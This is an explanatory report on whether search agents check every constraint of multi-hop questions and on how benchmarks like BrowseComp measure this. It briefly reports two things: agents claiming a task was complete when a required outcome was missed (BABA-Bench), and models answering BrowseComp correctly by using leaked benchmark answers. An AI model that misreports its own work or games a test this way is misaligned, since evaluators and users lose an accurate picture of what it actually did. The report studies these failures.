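# Whether search agents check every requirement of a multi-hop question, and how their checking is measured

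## Search agents, questions with several constraints, and what counts as checking one

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by alternating reasoning with searching and reading pages over many turns. Developers often call these "deep research" agents. According to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), which describes an open model from Alibaba, an agent can do in tens of minutes what would take a person several hours. A person who has to repeat the agent's checks saves little of that time.

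Hard questions often have several requirements that the answer must meet. An agent can name the right answer after checking only some of them, and readers can't tell from the answer alone which ones it checked. Measuring how often this happens requires defining "checked", because the word can mean at least three things.

### The search loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out the pattern that most current agents follow. At each turn the model writes a passage of reasoning, called a thought, and then issues an action, such as a search query. The surrounding software runs the action and adds the result, called an observation, to the text that the model works from at the next turn. A thought's only effect is to add text that later turns can use. The loop ends when the model issues an answer as its action or reaches a limit on the number of turns.

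*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a small example in which a model is asked who was president of the United States when the iPhone came out. The model writes that it first needs the release date, searches for it, and finds June 29, 2007. It then writes that it needs the president at that time, looks this up, and finds George W. Bush's term, 2001 to 2009. In its last thought before answering, it writes that the term covers June 2007.

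The full record of a run is its trajectory. In the usual notation,

$$\mathcal{H}_T = \big[(\tau_0, a_0, o_0),\ (\tau_1, a_1, o_1),\ \ldots,\ (\tau_T, a_T)\big],$$

where $\tau_t$ is the thought at turn $t$, $a_t$ the action and $o_t$ the observation. The last action, $a_T$, is the answer, so no observation follows it. The model draws each thought and action from a distribution that depends on everything so far: $\tau_t, a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \mathcal{H}_{t-1})$. The question's requirements have no place of their own in this scheme. They sit in the text of the question, and the model decides when it has done enough. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, make the same point: a trajectory of this form does not guarantee that the agent has verified every requirement.

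Systems differ in what they return to the agent as an observation. The 2022 agent had a simple Wikipedia tool that returned the first five sentences of an article. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, gave a GPT-5.4 agent a more typical modern set-up, in which a search returns up to ten ranked results, each with a title, an address and a snippet, and the agent then decides whether to open any of the pages. In *LiteResearcher* (2026), opening a page returns only a summary, which depends on what the agent asked about the page. An agent can therefore open a page that contains a fact without receiving that fact, so its evidence should be judged by the text returned to it.

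Even that can overstate what the model had in its context at the end. In Tongyi DeepResearch's mode for long tasks, the model works from the question, a running report that it keeps rewriting, and the latest action and observation, rather than from the whole history. A passage from turn 5 is still in the log at turn 60, but the model may have only its own summary of it.

Search logs have also grown so long that few users will read them through. Yao and colleagues stopped their agent after seven steps on multi-hop questions because they found that more steps did not help. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent, MiroThinker, ran a median of about a hundred searches per question on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard browsing questions.

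### Constraints, parallel and sequential

The answer to a multi-hop question depends on facts from more than one place. Questions in HotpotQA, the set that Yao and colleagues used, require reasoning over two or more Wikipedia passages. A constraint is one requirement that the question places on its answer, and a candidate is any person, place or value that the agent considers as a possible answer.

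One question from the work of Ko and colleagues will serve as the main example. It asks which rabbi had worked, as of August 3, 2024, both for Reform Congregation Keneseth Israel, a synagogue in Philadelphia, and for Congregation Beth Israel in West Hartford, Connecticut. The reference answer is Abraham J. Feldman, who served Keneseth Israel from 1920 to 1925 and Beth Israel from 1925 to 1968. Ko and colleagues split the question into four constraints:

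- C1: the person is a rabbi.
- C2: the person worked for Keneseth Israel in Philadelphia.
- C3: the person worked for Beth Israel in West Hartford.
- C4: the person had held both positions by August 3, 2024.

A language model split the questions into constraints, following written rules. Each constraint has to be stated explicitly in the question, too small to divide further, and checkable against an outside source. Requirements on the form of the answer do not count.

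How a question is split into constraints affects how strict the check is. C1 adds almost nothing here, and C4 follows once the agent has dates for C2 and C3, so someone else might reasonably have written two constraints instead of four. Sang and colleagues have some evidence that people agree on such splits. Two annotators reviewed 1,685 constraints from 270 questions and disagreed on 39. But a language model had proposed those splits, and it is easier to agree on a proposed split than on one made from scratch.

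C2 and C3 are parallel constraints, meaning they apply to the same unknown person and an agent can check them in either order. It can look up Beth Israel's past rabbis and check each against Keneseth Israel, or start with Keneseth Israel instead.

Sequential constraints form a chain, in which the agent cannot check one until an earlier one has revealed an intermediate entity. Suppose the question went further, adding that the rabbi who served both congregations came to Philadelphia as an assistant and asking which school his senior rabbi there founded. The agent first has to find Feldman, whose biography gives the senior rabbi's name, Joseph Krauskopf. It can then search for Krauskopf and find the history on Keneseth Israel's website, which credits him with founding the National Farm School in 1896. The longer question contains the shorter one as its first step, so a single question can mix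 both kinds of constraint.

In a chain, an agent that skips a link usually has nothing to search for next, unless the model already knows the missing name from training. With parallel constraints, the agent can leave one unchecked and still answer. Once Feldman's name turns up on a page about Beth Israel, the agent can stop, and the loop will accept his name as an answer even if the search has returned nothing about Keneseth Israel. Whether some of the constraints already single out one person is a separate question of logic. Ko and colleagues chose parallel questions partly because each requirement can be tested on its own.

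Researchers differ in how they separate parallel questions from sequential ones. Ko and colleagues kept questions with a single unknown and at least three independent constraints on it, taking 99 of their 215 questions from BrowseComp. Sang and colleagues took their sequential questions from BrowseComp because their classifier labeled almost all of it sequential. One of their rules counts a broad research question as sequential when its answer is an obscure item left after applying many dissimilar constraints. Both descriptions can be accurate, since BrowseComp has more than a thousand questions, but a result for "parallel" questions in one study may not apply to the other.

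### Truth, support and belief

Take one candidate and one constraint, say Feldman and C2. There are three separate things to ask about the pair.

Is the constraint true of the candidate? Feldman worked for Keneseth Israel from 1920, and no search changes that.

Ko and colleagues use "evidential support" to describe whether the retrieved text shows that a candidate meets a constraint, which can be satisfied, refuted or unknown. This resembles the labels in FEVER, an older fact-checking dataset that Yao and colleagues also used, where each claim is supported, refuted or lacking enough information. However, a FEVER label depends on whether Wikipedia contains a suitable passage, while evidential support depends on whether the agent retrieved one during that run. Before the first search, every constraint is therefore unknown for every candidate, including the correct one.

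An agent's "belief" about a constraint here means only what its written reasoning states or assumes. Ko and colleagues again use three values: the reasoning affirms the constraint, denies it, or leaves it unaddressed. The written reasoning may leave out things that shaped the model's output. Sang and colleagues accept the same limit for their own method, which cannot detect an influence that never appears in the log.

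Whether a constraint is true, whether the retrieved text supports it, and what the agent writes about it can occur in almost any combination. A model may have read about Feldman in training and write that he served in Philadelphia without retrieving any text that supports the claim. The constraint is then true and affirmed, but its support is unknown. An outdated page can support a constraint that is false. An agent can also retrieve a sentence showing that its preferred candidate fails a constraint and write nothing about that constraint, which is then false, refuted and unaddressed.

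An agent's unsupported belief often starts with text that comes close to supporting it. When Ko and colleagues ran an agent on the rabbi question, it settled on Stephen Fuchs, a former senior rabbi of Beth Israel. It reasoned that he had been on the staff of Keneseth Israel because of a snippet about a wedding he had officiated, but officiating at a wedding doesn't show that he worked for the congregation.

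An even closer near miss is Rodeph Shalom's online biography of its rabbi emeritus, Alan D. Fuchs. Rodeph Shalom is another Philadelphia congregation, and Alan Fuchs did serve as a rabbi at Keneseth Israel. An agent searching for "Rabbi Fuchs" and "Keneseth Israel" could retrieve that page, but even if everything on it were accurate, it would not support C2 for Stephen Fuchs. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) treats a general form of this error, in which an agent takes the answer to a neighbouring question, supported by true evidence, and applies it to the question it was asked.

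### Correct or incorrect, verified or underverified

For Ko and colleagues, an answer is verified when the retrieved text shows that it satisfies every constraint. It is underverified when the text refutes at least one constraint or leaves it open. In symbols, the answer $a_T$ is underverified if $E(a_T, C_i) \neq$ satisfied for some constraint $C_i$, where $E$ stands for evidential support. This definition doesn't depend on whether the answer is true or whether the agent believes it, so a correct answer can be underverified even if the agent's reasoning sounds confident.

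Correctness is a separate judgement. In practice, an answer counts as correct if it matches the reference answer. Combining the two judgements gives four cases. The examples all use the rabbi question, and the false listing in the lower left cell is invented.

| | Verified | Underverified |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | The agent answers "Feldman" after reading a biography with his years at both congregations. | The agent answers "Feldman" after reading about his years at Beth Israel. Nothing it retrieved connects him with Keneseth Israel. |
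| **Incorrect** | The agent answers "Stephen Fuchs" after reading about his years at Beth Israel and a web page that wrongly lists him as a former assistant rabbi of Keneseth Israel. | The agent answers "Stephen Fuchs" after reading about his years at Beth Israel and about one wedding connected with Keneseth Israel. |

The lower left cell contains answers that were graded incorrect even though every constraint was recorded as supported. Ko and colleagues reviewed 37 such cases from one of their agents, with the help of a language model that could search the web. Most of them, 24, were faults in the answer key, which had left out an acceptable answer. Six were reasoning errors, such as naming an event when the answer should have been a date. In five, the agent had found support for its answer, but the sources were unreliable or outdated. In the remaining two, the automatic grader had recorded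 support that was not there.

The upper right cell holds answers that an accuracy score counts as successes even though the agent did not check every constraint. Yao and colleagues give an early hint of how common these are. They read 50 correct runs of their search agent and 50 correct runs of a model that reasoned without searching, and found invented facts or reasoning in 6% of the first set and 14% of the second. The samples are small, and inventing facts or reasoning is a narrower fault than missing a check.

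In a more recent study, Selvam and Ghosh ran the same agent on the same 100 hard questions with three commercial search services. It answered 25 correctly with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl. A model judge then labelled each search result and page the agent had seen by whether it was sufficient on its own to reach the reference answer. The agent saw such evidence on 33 questions with Brave, 24 with Tavily and 19 with Firecrawl. At least seven of the 26 correct answers with Firecrawl therefore came without any single item that the judge counted as sufficient. Some of the seven may have come from combining two pages, which a judge working one item at a time would miss, and some may be labelling errors. The rest would be answers from the model's memory, or guesses.

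Users have reason to care about this cell because they can't tell it apart from the one below it. In both underverified examples, the agent has good evidence for Beth Israel but none for employment at Keneseth Israel, and it returns a rabbi's name. Only one of the names is right, and a user who doesn't already know the answer can tell which only by doing the missing check.

An agent's claim that it has finished a task is weak evidence that it has. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases. Of 717 closing summaries that clearly claimed the case was complete, 233 (32%) came from runs that had missed a required outcome. Search agents do a different task, so the rate itself does not transfer to them.

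## When checking only some constraints is logically enough

An agent that gives the right answer without checking every constraint may have guessed well, or it may have checked enough constraints to rule out every other candidate, in which case the rest follow logically. In *FORT-Searcher*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) formally describe when a subset of constraints is enough. They generate training questions for search agents and were concerned that a question with many clues can still be easy.

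### Identifying subsets

Deng and colleagues write a question as

$$q = (\mathcal{X}, C_q, \Sigma),$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of candidates, $C_q$ is the set of constraints and $\Sigma$ is the retrieval interface, such as a web search engine. Each constraint $c$ is a test that gives 1 for a candidate that satisfies it and 0 for a candidate that does not. For any subset $P$ of the constraints,

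$$\mathrm{Ans}(P) = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : c(x) = 1 \text{ for all } c \in P\}$$

is the set of candidates that satisfy everything in $P$. The account assumes that exactly one candidate, $y^*$, satisfies the full set, so $\mathrm{Ans}(C_q) = \{y^*\}$. A subset $P$ is identifying if $\mathrm{Ans}(P) = \{y^*\}$ as well, meaning that the constraints in $P$ single out the answer without help from the others.

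*Open Data Synthesis For Deep Research* (2025) similarly describes research questions as nested constraints that narrow the candidates to one valid answer. In *Glasseek*'s (2026) questions, several candidates may fit a single chain of clues, but only one fits all the chains.

A small invented example has five candidates, A to E, and four constraints. A tick means that the candidate satisfies the constraint.

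| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| $c_2$ | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| $c_3$ | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| $c_4$ | ✓ | | | ✓ | |

Only A satisfies all four constraints. No single constraint identifies A, since even the narrowest, $c_4$, leaves both A and D. Four of the six pairs also leave a rival: $c_1$ and $c_2$ leave B, $c_1$ and $c_3$ leave C, $c_1$ and $c_4$ leave D, and $c_2$ and $c_3$ leave E. The other two pairs, $\{c_2, c_4\}$ and $\{c_3, c_4\}$, leave only A. Every set of three that includes $c_4$ contains one of these two pairs, so it also leaves only A. The remaining set of three, $\{c_1, c_2, c_3\}$, leaves only A too, but all three of its constraints are needed.

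The minimal identifying subsets are therefore $\{c_2, c_4\}$, $\{c_3, c_4\}$ and $\{c_1, c_2, c_3\}$, where "minimal" means that no member can be dropped. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) defines a similar notion for problems with missing information, but uses "minimal" only for sets of the smallest possible size, which would exclude $\{c_1, c_2, c_3\}$.

An agent that finds which candidates satisfy $c_2$ and $c_4$ can stop there and be certain the answer is A. An agent that checks $c_1$ and $c_2$ instead also checks two of the four constraints, but A and B both remain, and a random guess between them is right half the time. Averaged over all six pairs of constraints, an agent that checks one pair and then guesses at random among the remaining candidates is right two-thirds of the time.

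Real agents rarely guess at random, because they tend to find one candidate first. On the rabbi question, the Beth Israel constraint leaves two candidates, Abraham Feldman and Stephen Fuchs, and the agent Ko and colleagues ran chose Fuchs.

*CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how often real questions include facts that aren't needed to identify the answer. The researchers adapted 80 questions from *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, and split each question into the single facts that support its answer. A language model labelled a fact "required" if removing it would leave the answer ambiguous or underdetermined, and "confirmatory" if it only backed up a constraint without narrowing the field. One of the researchers reviewed the results. About 70% of the facts were required. An agent could skip any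 one of the other 30%, but it might not be able to skip them all together. In the example above, removing any single constraint doesn't make the answer ambiguous, so this test would label all four confirmatory.

### The fewest searches that could be enough

Deng and colleagues then ask how little searching could be enough for an idealized solver that relies only on evidence. The solver has no prior knowledge of the question's subject, and its queries can use only names and values that appear in the question or in something it has already retrieved. It may answer only when its evidence shows that a candidate satisfies every constraint in some identifying subset.

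The cost of verifying a subset $P$ depends on two quantities. The evidence cost, $M_{\text{ev}}(P)$, is the smallest number of retrieval calls that would return evidence for every constraint in $P$ if the solver could issue any query at any time. The dependency depth, $\text{dep}(P)$, reflects the order in which queries become possible. On any workable route there is a longest chain of queries in which each one needs a name or value that an earlier one revealed, and $\text{dep}(P)$ is the length of that chain on the route where it is shortest. The result is a lower bound:

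$$D_{\text{post}}(q) \;\geq\; \min_{P \in I_q} \max\{M_{\text{ev}}(P),\ \text{dep}(P)\}.$$

Here $I_q$ is the collection of all identifying subsets, and $D_{\text{post}}(q)$ is the lowest expected number of retrieval calls such a solver can achieve, counting only its successful runs.

A successful run must collect evidence for some identifying subset $P$, which takes at least $M_{\text{ev}}(P)$ calls. It must also issue the queries in $P$'s longest chain one after another, which takes at least $\text{dep}(P)$ calls. It therefore needs at least the larger of these two numbers. Since any identifying subset is enough, the lower bound is the minimum of this value over all identifying subsets.

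Suppose that in the five-candidate example, verifying $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ for A takes one query each, written from the question's own words. Verifying $c_4$ takes three queries, because its query needs a name that the question doesn't give, and finding that name takes two earlier queries, the second of which depends on the first. Checking all four constraints then takes six queries.

The subset $\{c_1, c_2, c_3\}$ has an evidence cost of 3 and a depth of 1. The subset $\{c_2, c_4\}$ has an evidence cost of only 2, because evidence cost excludes the work of finding the missing name, but its depth is 3. The larger number is 3 for both subsets, and no other identifying subset has a lower maximum. The bound is therefore 3 calls, half as many as checking everything would take, and the solver can achieve it by verifying $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$.

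If a single page about A covers $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, and a search using the question's own words returns that page, then one call verifies an identifying subset and the minimum falls to 1. It would stay at 1 even if the writer added twenty more constraints or put a much longer chain of searches behind $c_4$, because it depends only on the identifying subset that takes the fewest calls to verify. Deng and colleagues call this "one-query collapse".

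The result concerns whether a short route exists, but an agent may need many searches to find it. Because $D_{\text{post}}$ counts only successful runs, a solver that finds the right query once in a hundred attempts and otherwise gives up would still have a $D_{\text{post}}$ of 1.

### Four kinds of shortcut

Deng and colleagues list four features that can make a question take less work to solve than its writer intended. The table shows the effect of each one separately on the example, using the amounts of work given above.

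| Shortcut | Change to the example | Effect on the bound | Fewest calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 3 |
| Evidence co-coverage | One page shows that A satisfies $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ | $M_{\text{ev}}$ of $\{c_1, c_2, c_3\}$ falls from 3 to 1 | 1 |
| Single-clue selectivity | Narrower wording makes A the only candidate that satisfies $c_2$ | $\{c_2\}$ joins the identifying subsets | 1 |
| Exposed constants | The question includes the name needed for $c_4$ | $\text{dep}$ of $\{c_2, c_4\}$ falls from 3 to 1 | 2 |
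| Prior-knowledge binding | The model remembers A from training | None | 3 for the idealized solver, possibly 0 for the model |

Evidence co-coverage means that one retrieved item supports several constraints. For example, one question from Deng and colleagues describes a Pacific holding company that grew out of businesses in Apia, Samoa, started by someone in the hospitality trade. A single search returned a snippet that named Grey Investment Group and described its tourism business and regional holdings.

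Single-clue selectivity means that one clue, or a small group of clues, rules out all or nearly all candidates except the answer. Another question asks for a year that fits four clues, including the opening of a refugee convention for signature and an American network's first regular colour broadcast. The agent searched for the broadcast alone, found 1951, and checked the other clues with that year already in mind. This kind of shortcut gives the solver more identifying subsets to choose from, but it doesn't make evidence easier to reach. If only A satisfied $c_4$ in the example, $\{c_4\}$ would be an identifying subset, but the minimum would stay at 3 because the solver would still need the chain of three queries.

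Exposed constants are names, values or distinctive phrases in the question that the agent can search for directly. For example, a question about a Canadian union leader quoted his statement that people "want to work, not protest". The agent copied the phrase into a query, and the results named Jack Munro.

With prior-knowledge binding, the model connects the clues to the answer before retrieving any support. For example, when asked about a queen who died after a naval battle in the wars that a Roman conqueror set off, the model proposed Cleopatra before its first search. The bound doesn't change, because it assumes an idealized solver without this knowledge, but a real agent can finish in fewer calls than the bound.

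Of the four shortcuts, prior knowledge is the most worrying for checking, because an agent that answers from memory may have retrieved no evidence at all. An agent that completes any of the other three has still retrieved evidence for an identifying subset of the constraints. However, any agent that has a candidate can still check the remaining constraints, and a shortcut usually makes this easier by giving it a name to search for.

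### What an agent must know to stop early

If exactly one candidate satisfies the whole question, and an agent has shown that A satisfies an identifying subset of the constraints, then A must satisfy the rest. Further searches cannot change the answer, so a user who only wants the right name loses nothing if the agent stops early, even though the answer is still underverified. With the call counts above, stopping early would also save three of the six calls.

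The weak point is the phrase "an identifying subset". The idealized solver may stop only when the constraints it has checked single out one answer, but the rule doesn't require evidence that they do. This is acceptable in a lower bound, but a real agent would need that evidence, and to get it, the agent would have to know about the other candidates.

Suppose the agent has shown that A satisfies $c_2$ and $c_4$. To know that it can stop, it must also know that B and E fail $c_4$, that D fails $c_2$, and that C fails either one, which makes six facts in all. If the agent instead checks all four constraints for A, it needs only four facts, because the guarantee of a single answer rules out the other candidates. Stopping early saves work only if the agent can exclude those candidates with little work. For example, a complete list of everyone who satisfies $c_4$ would leave only D to exclude.

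The agent may also not know which other candidates exist. If a sixth candidate, F, satisfies $c_2$ and $c_4$ but not $c_1$ or $c_3$, then the subset $\{c_2, c_4\}$ fits both A and F and no longer identifies a single answer. An agent that had never heard of A could check those two constraints for F, find good evidence for both, and answer F. Checking either $c_1$ or $c_3$ would reveal the mistake.

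Deng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot compute the exact size of $\mathrm{Ans}(P)$ on the open web, because there is no complete table to consult and they would have to find every candidate that fits. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues have the same difficulty with a fixed collection, since nobody can check all of its 553 million documents for another candidate that fits. They exclude a candidate only when a document shows that it fails a constraint, so an agent that searches for evidence that B satisfies $c_4$ and finds nothing has not excluded B.

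Wrong candidates often satisfy much of a question. Each of the four wrong candidates in the original table satisfies two of the four constraints. In *FineVerify*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model split questions into separate checks and test candidate answers against each one. The model labelled 43% of the checks as supported for five wrong answers from GPT-5-mini to *BrowseComp-Plus* questions, and 81% for five from Gemini-3-flash. Ten answers are a small sample, but they show that a wrong candidate can pass most of the checks.

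Agents do commit to candidates like these. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reports 63 failures by a web-search agent on questions from the same benchmark. The agent found no answer in 33 of them. In the other 30, it chose a candidate that satisfied only some of the clues, each time citing at least one source.

Stopping early also depends on the agent reading its evidence correctly. Suppose it misreads a page and concludes that B satisfies $c_4$. Since B does satisfy $c_2$, the agent now has what looks like support for an identifying subset and answers B. Checking $c_1$ wouldn't help, because B satisfies that too, but checking $c_3$ would reveal that something is wrong. When people reviewed the checks that Zhao and colleagues had collected for wrong candidates, they found that the evidence did not justify five of the 93 "supported" labels. Checking logically redundant constraints can therefore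 still catch mistakes.

### Whether there is exactly one answer

Questions are also less certain to have a single answer than the formal account implies. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp, began with 404 hard questions. Its developers ran several AI systems on them and had people check whether any of the alternative answers also met all the constraints. They rejected 115 questions, more than a quarter, as ambiguous.

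Deng and colleagues also audited their own questions. Of 50 that had needed no revision, 94% had a unique answer. Of 50 drafts that their test agent had at first failed to solve and that they later repaired, 72% had a unique answer before the repair and 90% afterwards.

Checking every constraint for one candidate isn't enough either when several candidates satisfy them all. Zhao and colleagues found a question about a player's previous team. The reference answer was Jin Air Green Wings, but the player had also been on Ever8 Winners, and both answers passed every check. An agent that fully verified one would have had no reason to suspect there was another.

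Benchmark writers try to ensure that each question has a single answer, but ordinary users often leave out the detail that would identify it. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025; a separate team from FORT-Searcher's) imitates this with 210 questions. Each has an obscure target and a better-known rival, and describes the target using only what the two have in common. In the example, the question would give only $c_1$ and $c_2$, and B would be famous. Agents could search, and they could ask yes-or-no questions of a simulated user who knew the missing details. The best of 17 models answered 13.73% of the questions correctly. When the models received the missing details at the start, the best score was 71.50%. More checking would not have closed this gap, since both candidates satisfy everything in the question. The agent had to notice the ambiguity and ask the user.

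### When a constraint is wrong

A question can also contain a mistake, so that no answer satisfies every constraint. In the example with the original five candidates, the writer might have got $c_4$ wrong, so that it is true of D instead of A.

| Constraints checked | Candidates left in the original question | Candidates left with the mistake in $c_4$ |
|---|---|---|
| $c_1, c_2$ | A, B | A, B |
| $c_1, c_4$ | A, D | D |
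| $c_2, c_4$ | A | none |
| $c_3, c_4$ | A | none |
| $c_1, c_2, c_3$ | A | A |
| all four | A | none |

An agent that checks $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ arrives at A and stops. If it relies on the guarantee of a single answer, it will also wrongly infer that A satisfies $c_4$. Another agent that starts with $c_1$ and $c_4$ arrives at D. The agents disagree, but each has one candidate left and no evidence of an error. To discover the mistake, an agent has to check $c_4$ together with $c_2$ or $c_3$.

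Published benchmarks contain mistakes like this. One question that Zhao and colleagues examined describes a film by saying that the author of an article about it received an architecture award, the AIA Henry Adams Medal, but the medallist was a different person. The team found such errors by looking at runs in which the model gave the reference answer but at least one check failed. Across 200 *BrowseComp-Plus* questions, they confirmed ten faulty ones, including those with more than one valid answer.

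The best reply to a question that contains a mistake depends on the kind of mistake. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues found a question about a country's independence date that referred to a former "head of state". The intended person, Moana Carcasses, had been Vanuatu's prime minister, and so its head of government. They corrected the description and the answer stayed the same. *BrowseComp-Plus* reports a mistake that is harder to dismiss in one of the original BrowseComp questions, which asks for a book whose author later returned to acting. The author of the book in the answer key and the actor are two people with the same name. A user who made that mistake might want the actor's book, if there is one, or might care only about the book they half remember.

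In the five-candidate example, a helpful reply would name A and point out that it fails $c_4$. To do this, the agent must have checked $c_4$ and be willing to report the problem. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this willingness in general tool-using agents, with tasks such as managing files and bookings. Each task had one version that the agent should carry out and another with a single change that meant it should decline or ask. Conflicting constraints were one of eight reasons for declining. The best of 17 models handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of the pairs.

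Access to search can make models worse at declining unanswerable questions. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding search lowered accuracy at declining such questions by 12.8%, though it raised accuracy on answerable ones by 24.0% on average.

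## What final-answer scores can and cannot show

Most published results for search agents are a single score, the share of questions on which the final answer matched the answer key. Skipping a constraint affects this score only if it changes the answer. On BrowseComp, which many developers report, an agent can often skip constraints without lowering its score. Skipping one is more likely to lower the score on some other tests, which ask for a complete list of answers or pair each question with an altered version.

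### BrowseComp's questions and their grading

*BrowseComp* (2025), by Wei, Sun and colleagues at OpenAI, presents a benchmark of 1,266 questions that human trainers wrote backwards. They started with a known answer, such as a person, event or document, and combined several of its characteristics, each shared by many other things, into a question. One example asks for a paper presented between 2018 and 2023 at EMNLP, a conference on language technology, whose first author was an undergraduate at Dartmouth College and whose fourth author was an undergraduate at the University of Pennsylvania. The answer is "Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers".

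Trainers also had to make the questions hard. They confirmed that OpenAI's models at the time failed to answer them, and that a few simple searches did not bring up the answer on the first page of results.

Wei and colleagues wanted answers that are hard to find but easy to verify. Given the title of the EMNLP paper, a person can show that it satisfies the constraints by looking up only the conference, the year and the education of two people. Finding the paper without the title might mean going through thousands of papers and their authors' biographies. Showing that no other paper satisfies the constraints would require the same long search.

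For that reason, Wei and colleagues could not guarantee that each question has only one answer. They asked trainers to write about subjects they knew well enough to be reasonably confident that the answer was unique, and to add constraints if they had doubts. This is a sensible precaution, but an agent that ignores a redundant constraint still gets full marks.

A trial with people gives some idea of how easy verification is in practice. Working without AI, trainers attempted 1,255 questions written by others and could give up on a question after two hours. They gave up on 888 and believed they had solved the other 367, but 50 of those answers, about one in seven, did not match the answer key. Some of the 50 will be the trainers' mistakes, and others may be second valid answers or errors in the key.

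The agent returns an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. A language model then grades the response, with instructions to consider only whether the exact answer matches the key, so grading doesn't check any constraints. An agent could use the explanation to set out its evidence for each constraint, but this wouldn't raise its score. In a guide from Anthropic to reproducing such scores, a program likewise extracts the final answer and a separate model grades it. The grading model stays the same whichever model is under test, so that the scores are comparable.

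### The current scores

The best system in the original BrowseComp paper, OpenAI's deep research agent, scored 51.5%. By October 2026, the leaderboard site Steel.dev listed six systems above 90%, and in November LLM Reference, another site that collects scores, listed LongCat-2.5 at 91.9%. The highest figure below comes from an Anthropic system card, which R&D World (2026) summarized.

| System | Set-up | BrowseComp score |
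|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | several agents | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | four agents in parallel | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | one agent | 91.5% |
| Kimi K3 | one model, with its history condensed when it grows too long | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | one agent, up to 10 million tokens (word pieces) | 90.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | one agent | 88.0% |
| FORT-Searcher-4B | a small model that Deng and colleagues trained on their own questions | 74.4% |

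These scores measure a whole system, including the model, its search tools and the software that runs it. Mythos 5 scored 5.3 points higher when it worked as several agents. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scored 78.6% or 69.0% depending only on how the software handled a history that had grown too long. OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, holds the model fixed and varies the search provider and the number of search turns. Its best combination, Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity's search and up to 25 turns, scored 89.0%, with a 95% confidence range from 86.2% to 91.3%. Live search engines also make scores harder to compare, which is one reason *BrowseComp-Plus* replaced them with a fixed collection of documents.

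The order of the leading systems means little, because even on all 1,266 questions, a score near 91% has a sampling error of about 1.6 points either way, enough to cover the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, found that for a fixed amount of computing, testing more questions lowered the standard error by 33% compared with having the model answer five times from the same search, and by 12.6% compared with running three searches per question.

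Even a more precise score would give at most a lower limit on the share of answers that are underverified. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%. If it answered every question, the answer key is right and the sources are reliable, then each wrong answer fails a constraint that the agent cannot have verified, so at least 8.5% of its answers are underverified. The score sets no upper limit, because the agent might have had full support for all of its correct answers or for none of them. As scores rise, the lower limit falls towards zero, and we can infer less about checking from accuracy.

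Some correct answers involve no checking, since models can answer some BrowseComp questions from memory without searching. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that models can also answer correctly without research by using leaked benchmark answers.

Wrong answers are also hard to interpret. Poria and Zhou, who helped create the WebDetective benchmark, object that a single pass rate doesn't show whether an agent searched too little, made poor use of what it knew, or declined when it should have answered.

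A higher BrowseComp score does not necessarily mean that a system checks more carefully. MiroMind built MiroThinker-H1 around verification, and it scored 88.2%, below several systems whose developers do not claim to have built them that way. It may still check more constraints than they do, because extra checks would raise its score only where they led it to replace a wrong candidate with a right one.

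The number of searches doesn't show whether an agent checked every requirement either. Deng and colleagues ran one agent on several public sets of training questions, including OpenSeeker. Its successful runs on OpenSeeker took about 50 retrieval calls each, but the correct answer had typically appeared by the second or third turn. In 20% of these runs, the model named the answer before it appeared in any retrieved text. The later calls may have been careful verification or detours, and both would produce the same final answer and much the same count.

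### What earlier multi-hop tests taught

Researchers ran into this problem before search agents existed, when multi-hop tests supplied the text along with the question. In the standard version of HotpotQA, a model receives ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts the question was meant to combine. The usual score is F1, which here measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

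*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that could not combine information from different paragraphs. It read each question's ten paragraphs separately, proposed an answer from each, and returned the one it rated most likely. Its F1 of 67 was close to the scores of the best multi-hop models of the time. People also answered more than 80% of the questions without seeing all the paragraphs that each question was meant to require.

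For example, one question asks for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve in the Congo was set up to protect. The intended route goes from the reserve to the bonobo and then to its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal that plausibly fits the question, and it mentions a former name, so a reader can answer without finding out what the reserve protects.

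*Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Chen and Durrett, 2019) tested models that considered each sentence on its own. These models could not connect facts from two places, yet they solved a large share of both HotpotQA and an older dataset, WikiHop. On the original multiple-choice form of WikiHop, a model could do well by reading only the question and the answer options.

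These studies show that a model can score well without combining facts, but not whether the models meant to combine facts actually did so. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test for this, where "DiRe" stands for disconnected reasoning. For a question that needs two paragraphs, the researchers run the model twice, removing a different one of the two each time. If either run gives the correct answer, the model could have reached it without connecting the two paragraphs. XLNet, then a recent large model, had an F1 of 72 on HotpotQA. By this test, 54 of those points were available through disconnected reasoning and only 18 required combining facts, roughly the same number as for a much simpler model.

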